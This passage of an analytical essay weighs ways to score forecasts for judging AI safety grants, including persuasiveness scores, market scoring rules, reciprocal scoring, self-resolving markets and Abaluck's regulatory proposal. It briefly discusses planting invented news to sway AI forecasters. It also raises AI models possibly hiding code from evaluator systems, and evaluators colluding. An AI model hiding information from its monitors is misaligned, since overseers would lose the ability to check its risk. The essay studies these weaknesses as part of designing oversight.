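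Neither study tested forecasts of an AI catastrophe, which start at a few percent and may move by fewer points. But if a well-placed article about a new safety institute lowered a 6% forecast by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would still have a bigger effect than most grants. Taking the median of several AI models, as the Forecasting Research Institute's weekly dashboard does, does little to prevent this when they all find the same article.

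Filtering out suspicious articles helps, but it also removes real evidence. A model asked to identify invented articles caught the fakes but also rejected nearly half the genuine news. The strongest combination of defences that Zhang and Stadie tried discarded 39% of the genuine news, changed 29% of the forecasts when there was no attack, and still failed against a more persistent attacker. Part of it also requires control of the collection the forecaster searches, which a system that reads the open web doesn't have.

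An evaluator judging one grant could instead hide everything that the grantee and its allies had published. This might remove most of a campaign's publicity and leave independent reports of what politicians did, but for a small research group it might remove the only evidence that the research exists.

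## Payment rules meant to reward only justified shifts

An evaluator who cannot protect a panel from persuasion can try to make misleading persuasion unprofitable. The Future Fund offered money for changing its probabilities, whether or not the change later proved right. Karger and colleagues suggest waiting for the outcome and rewarding only arguments that made readers' forecasts more accurate.

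### The persuasiveness formula

In their scheme, people forecast events that will resolve, read an argument and forecast again. When the outcomes are known, the organisers compare each reader's squared error before and after reading. Over N pairs of forecasts,

persuasiveness = (1/N) × sum of [(p − y)² − (p′ − y)²],

where p is the forecast before reading, p′ is the forecast after reading, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An argument can earn a positive score by raising forecasts or by lowering them, as long as it brings them closer to the outcome.

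Consider an argument that moves readers from 10% to 5%. If the event does not happen, the author earns 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. If it does happen, the author gets 0.81 − 0.9025, a loss of 0.0925. When the true probability is π, the average payment is

0.0075 × (1 − π) − 0.0925 × π = 0.0075 − 0.1π,

which is positive only when π is below 7.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

An author can therefore push readers somewhat too far and still make money. If the true probability is 7%, an author who moves readers to 5% leaves them two points off instead of three and earns 0.0005 on average. Moving them to 7% would earn 0.0009, and moving them down to 3% would lose 0.0007. An author who knows the true probability earns the most on average by moving readers to exactly that number.

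Karger and colleagues would use the formula in a tournament where teams try to improve each other's forecasts. A team wins nothing if it shifts its rivals' forecasts a lot but makes them less accurate. They write that the rewards should go to "educators, not demagogues". Their example of a demagogue is a team that exaggerates how fast extreme weather is getting worse to win support for a carbon tax.

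For rare catastrophes they prefer a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If an argument moves readers from 1% to 0.01% when the true probability is 0.3%, they end up underestimating the danger thirtyfold. Under a squared-error score, the argument's author still profits on average, because 0.01% is only 0.29 points from the truth and 1% is 0.7 points away. Under the logarithmic score, the author loses money on average, because the penalty for giving 0.01% to something that happens is far larger than the penalty for giving it 1%.

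Some people would penalize forecasters more for underestimating existential risk than for overestimating it, since underestimates could lead to more deaths. Karger and colleagues object that this would give forecasters a reason to report higher risks than they believe. They would rather have forecasters report their true beliefs and let policy-makers decide how cautious to be.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

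The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, had already worked on a similar payment for traders. He wanted information markets to work even when few people trade. His market has a single public forecast, which traders change one after another. As *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) sets out the rule, each trader eventually receives

score of the new forecast − score of the previous forecast.

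If the score is the squared error with a minus sign, this is the persuasiveness formula with the market as its only reader.

Suppose the forecast starts at 10%, Ann lowers it to 5%, and Ben then raises it to 8%. If the event does not happen, Ann earns 0.0075 and Ben loses 0.0039. If it happens, Ann loses 0.0925 and Ben earns 0.0561. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes each trader as in effect paying the previous trader's score. The scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the sponsor owes only the improvement in score from the first forecast to the last, however many people trade. A person can trade even when no one else does, which would help in a market like the one on AI pauses that had attracted three people.

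A trader decides exactly how far to move the forecast, but when someone writes an argument, its readers decide. If the writer thinks the probability is 8% and readers overreact and lower their forecast from 10% to 2%, the writer can expect to lose money on a sound argument. Writers who fear this may add caveats, which is probably good for readers.

Both rules pay very little for small shifts. When an argument moves readers to the true probability, its average payment is the square of the shift. A justified move of five percentage points earns 0.0025, and a justified move of one basis point earns 0.00000001, or 1/250,000 as much. To pay $100,000 on average for moving a forecast from 10% to 9.99%, a sponsor would have to offer $10 trillion per unit of score. The author would then win about $200 million if no catastrophe occurred and owe $1.8 billion if one did.

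### A loss that nobody can collect

These rules discourage misleading reassurance only because whoever writes it expects to pay if the event happens. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to pay or collect. The table shows how this affects the payments for an argument that lowers readers' forecasts from 10% to 5%, at a rate of $1 million per unit of score.

| True risk of extinction | Average payment if losses could be collected | Average payment in fact |
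|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,500 | $7,350 |
| 5% | $2,500 | $7,125 |
| 7.5% | $0 | $6,938 |
| 10% | −$2,500 | $6,750 |
| 20% | −$12,500 | $6,000 |

In every world where anyone settles accounts, the person who lowered the forecast receives $7,500, and would receive $10,000 for persuading readers that the risk is zero. Someone who correctly warns readers that the risk is 20% instead of 10% owes $30,000 in those worlds. The warning would earn $170,000 in the other worlds, but nobody there settles accounts, so the money is never paid.

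Traders know this problem, and a commenter on a 2026 forum post, *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, cites a saying that one should always bet against the end of the world, because the losses won't matter if it comes. The commenter concludes that markets on nuclear war understate its probability. If a nuclear weapon has a 4% chance of destroying a major city, and money becomes worthless in a quarter of those cases, then money keeps its value in 99 of every 100 cases, and the city is destroyed in 3 of those 99. Traders should therefore price the bet at about 3% rather than 4%.

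A sponsor could ask authors for a deposit of $92,500, returned with interest if the world survives. An author who expected a catastrophe in 2045 would then be unable to spend that money beforehand. But few people would lock up so much until 2050 for a reward of $7,500. Payment would be less of a problem for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, since banks and courts might survive it, but the forecasts would still take decades to resolve. Researchers have therefore looked for something to score forecasts against in the meantime.

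### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. The organisers can calculate that median within days, even for a question about 2100. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

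That expectation is the weak point. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that careful modellers reach the same answer, the others must do it too in order to win.

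Private knowledge causes another problem, because a forecaster who has found an obscure but important article earns more by ignoring it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 misses it only 0.5% of the time. They also suggest keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams to stop friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers.

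In a June 2021 test of the method, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered too. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. A few very bad forecasters pull up the averages, so even the control group's median is below zero.

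| Group | People | Error of the central estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the central estimates and slightly worse on the full range. That is encouraging, but the forecasts were for less than a month ahead, on subjects with good data where superforecasters were known to be accurate. On the risk of extinction, people could become very good at predicting the superforecasters without getting closer to the truth.

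A second test, in the summer of 2020, was closer to what a funder of AI safety would need. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill that year, and how many it would kill if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams did not communicate but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a bundle of compulsory masks, free masks for every household and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to prevent the fewest.

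Some of the ranking agrees with later research. A study of 114 areas of Europe also found bans on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures. But the teams ranked the stay-at-home order the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was considerably stricter than many adopted in the United States.

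The teams agreed with each other but underestimated the size of the epidemic. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had passed 316,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who had privately expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have earned more by reporting something near 280,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

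The same error can make a misleading argument profitable. Suppose an argument lowers readers' estimate of AI risk from 10% to 5%, the second team's median is 4%, and the true risk is 15%. If the organisers use the second team's 4% in place of the outcome in the persuasiveness formula, the author earns 0.0036 − 0.0001 = 0.0035. Measured against the true risk, the argument increased the readers' squared error by 0.0075. An advocate whose article reaches both teams can create the consensus that the organisers then use to score it. This would be easy with AI forecasters, which tend to find the same articles.

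### Self-resolving markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) combines Hanson's rule with a stand-in for the truth. Traders report their forecasts one at a time and can see all earlier reports. After each report, the market has a small fixed probability of closing. When it closes, the last forecast serves as the truth, and earlier traders earn money for moving the market closer to it. The last few traders receive a flat fee because they could influence the final forecast too easily.

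The final trader has seen every earlier forecast and so knows more than anyone who traded before. If enough well-informed people trade after Ann, their information will outweigh any false impression she tries to create, so her best strategy is to report what she believes. The closing time is random, so nobody can plan to trade last and set their own payment.

If r is the final forecast, Ann's payment for moving the market from 10% to 5% is

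r × ln(0.05/0.10) + (1 − r) × ln(0.95/0.90).

She earns 0.009 if the market ends at 6% and loses 0.013 if it ends at 9%. Nobody has to wait for a catastrophe before settling the payment, and any loss can be collected. The question could also be one that never resolves, such as how much a law would reduce the risk.

The proof that honesty is the best strategy rests on five assumptions. Traders must be rational, care only about their average winnings, and know this of one another. They must all start from the same beliefs before receiving private information. Different pieces of information must lead to different forecasts, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones knew. Traders' information must be independent given the true answer. And each trader must contribute at least some minimum amount of information, but no single piece can be overwhelming.

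People who forecast AI catastrophe probably violate at least two of these. They read many of the same reports, so the hundredth trader may add almost no information beyond the first ten. They also start from very different beliefs. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises the possibility that traders of one kind will dismiss the others as idiots and that two camps will push the price back and forth. The groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and 20%. Ann's payment for lowering the forecast to 5% would therefore depend on who trades last. She would earn 0.053 if the last trader came from the sceptical group and lose 0.095 if the last trader came from the worried group.

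Traders could also all settle on repeating the current price. They would earn nothing, because they would never improve on the previous forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this outcome less plausible than honest trading and call for experiments to test which occurs. An open market would need a way to stop a grantee from using hundreds of accounts to raise the chance of making the final forecast.

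### Short-run indicators

Evaluators can also score forecasts of nearer events that do resolve. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a platform that would score long-range forecasts in stages, against early indicators and against what forecasters believe at a later date. It compares this to a futures exchange, which settles gains and losses every day instead of waiting for delivery. The later forecasters will have new evidence, but a campaign that misled the earlier ones may still mislead them.

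Karger and colleagues want indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another, so that each adds information. To choose among them, they take the difference between the average forecast if the indicator event happens and the average if it doesn't, then divide it by the typical spread of forecasts in each case. For example, forecasters might on average put the risk of catastrophe at 12% if a serious AI accident happens by 2030 and at 4% if it doesn't. If the spread is four points in both cases, the ratio is 2. If the spread is 20 points, the ratio is 0.4. A high ratio shows that forecasters agree about what an accident would mean, although they could all be wrong.

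Even a reliable indicator can fail as a measure of someone's work. With the same figures and a 50% chance of a publicly reported accident, the overall risk is 8%. A project that halves the chance of a reported accident appears to lower the risk to 6%. That is correct if the project prevents both accidents and whatever made them a danger sign. If the project instead teaches companies to keep accidents out of the news, the indicator improves by the same amount but the risk stays at 8%. An indicator measures a project's effect only if the project influences the long-run outcome entirely through what the indicator measures, and the usual relationship between the indicator and the outcome still holds.

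Economists have used this approach to estimate how programmes for children affect their adult lives, and they can check it against earlier participants who have since grown up. Researchers have no earlier group of civilisations in which to check how AI accidents relate to extinction, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how fast such links weaken with time. They argue that policy-makers can often manage with short-run forecasts, provided they can change course as new data arrive. This is reasonable for a danger that grows slowly and visibly, but much less so for one that arrives suddenly. The same kind of link is needed before the public uptake that FutureSearch forecast for AI safety grants can count as a reduction in risk.

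### Paying for knowledge and paying for safety

Even if a sponsor could overcome all these difficulties and pay perfectly for improvements in forecasts, the payments would go to the wrong people. If engineers cut a risk from 10% to 5% and tell nobody, forecasters stay at 10% and the engineers earn nothing. A journalist who later discovers what they did and persuades everyone that the risk is now 5% earns 0.0025 on average. An analyst who shows that a different risk is really 20%, not 10%, earns 0.01, four times as much, without changing either risk.

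Each payment is a reasonable price for information, but it does not depend on who caused the risk to rise or fall. If the risk had dropped to 5% by luck, the journalist would have earned the same amount for reporting it.

Paying for accuracy can encourage people to make their forecasts come true. Another commenter on the 2026 forum post cites an investigation into whether someone tampered with an airport thermometer used to settle bets on Polymarket. Similarly, someone who bets that an AI company will suffer a serious security breach has a reason to cause one.

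To credit people for changing the risk itself, an evaluator needs an estimate of ARM, the risk without their work minus the risk with it. The engineers would then receive five points of credit, the journalist would receive credit only for decisions that the article improved, and nobody would receive credit for luck. The persuasiveness formula and the other scoring rules can still help to choose and motivate the panel that makes this estimate. Panel members should earn money for accuracy on questions that resolve, but their pay should not depend on how much they find that a grant achieved.

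The grantee should have no way to lobby the panel members. An evaluator could keep the members' names secret until they had finished, give the panel a written case of fixed length from the grantee, and hire a critic to answer it. Where the case includes checkable claims, such as a prediction that three companies will adopt a tool by 2028, the evaluator could pay both sides with the persuasiveness formula. A grantee who exaggerated would then lose money to a critic who corrected the panel.

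This separates persuasion from payment, but it leaves the central estimate untested. A panel with an excellent record on company announcements may be poor at judging what would have happened without a grant. Two panels could predict each other's estimates, but that would bring back the risk that both make the same error. For a typical grant, the effect would still be far smaller than the disagreement among panel members.

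### Abaluck's proposal for regulation

Outside panels also know little about what happens inside AI companies. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes giving AI forecasters inside access and tying regulation to their forecasts. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting systems, called evaluators, that could read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one to twelve months if a company's current and planned research continued.

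Every forecast would need terms as precise as those of a betting contract. In one of Abaluck's examples, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to software developers before June 2028 without stronger protection against biological misuse. The evaluators would then forecast whether a biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029, with access to that model contributing substantially.

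If the probability of disaster rose above a set threshold, the company would have to pause developing its most advanced models, and people could carry out a thorough safety audit. The pause would end once the forecast probability of disaster, assuming that work resumed, had stayed below the threshold for a fixed period. The waiting period matters because a noisy forecast will sometimes dip below the threshold by chance. If that happened in 30% of weeks, the chance of it happening six weeks in a row would be about 1 in 1,400, assuming each week's error was independent. Abaluck doesn't set the threshold, but he thinks a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action.

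Abaluck wants the evaluators to pass several checks before any government relies on this. They should use their inside information to beat public forecasts of things like release dates and the test results of unreleased models. They should also be able to predict warning signs, such as how much one AI system can speed up the training of another, how much AI helps with laboratory work, and how well it persuades people to act. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with about four times for a skilled person. The evaluators should do better than superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions. Abaluck would add human forecasts until the evaluators have at least matched superforecasters. His own analysis, from June, put the best language models level with the median member of the public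 and behind superforecasters. In Metaculus's tournament that summer, the best bots came close to professional forecasters.

Evaluators with inside access would account for an engineer's quiet repair, which public forecasts would miss. But companies would also have a strong reason to influence what the evaluators read. Abaluck worries that companies would hide information to avoid a shutdown, and he recommends audits, large fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal charges. AI models might hide code from the evaluators too, and he doubts anyone can fully prevent this. To make collusion harder, he would use evaluators built from different models and not tell companies which ones. A company might still be able to sway the evaluators without hiding anything, because it writes all the research notes they read. In the experiments with invented news, a single article reversed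 most of the forecasts that disagreed with it.

The forecasts would also share a well-known weakness of conditional forecasts, which is that the condition can be evidence about the outcome. If OpenAI releases a model only when its own tests look good, then assuming that it releases GPT-7 means assuming that GPT-7's tests looked good, which is some evidence that the model is safe.

Abaluck says that counterfactual forecasts, which compare the risk with and without a particular regulation, are in principle more relevant to decisions. He doesn't use them as the trigger because they would depend heavily on the details of the regulation. A regulator could learn from his dashboard that some action is needed, but would still have to work out which one. For example, if the estimated risk is 8% with development continuing, a pause could lower it to 2%, or only to 7.9% if less careful companies carry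 on.

### Whether anyone acts on the forecasts

Abaluck's trigger would force a government to act on a forecast. At present, decision-makers can ignore forecasts, and some people think they mostly do. *Forecasting is Way Overrated*, written by a forecaster who once ranked first on Manifold, estimates that effective altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. It argues that this much money should have produced clear cases of forecasts improving decisions, just as supporters of bed nets can point to lower rates of malaria. It finds very few such cases and argues that the funding should stop.

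One commenter objected that he consults prediction markets every week. He had used markets on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate a conference centre and how many emergency supplies to keep there. The author found this interesting but not persuasive.

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the influence is confidential. He said the institute's work had informed leading AI companies' safety policies and that the institute had advised senior American national security officials, but he could give few details. His best public example is a forecast from the 2022 tournament that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, which helped inspire Open Philanthropy to offer funding for better tests. The funding decision did not depend on anyone's estimate of how much the new tests would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

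Rosenberg also conceded that forecasting has fallen far short of his hopes. In his experience, the forecasts that help decision-makers most are often about what a policy or safeguard would achieve, and prediction markets have no good way to collect them. He still considers fitting such forecasts to decision-makers' needs one of the field's big challenges.
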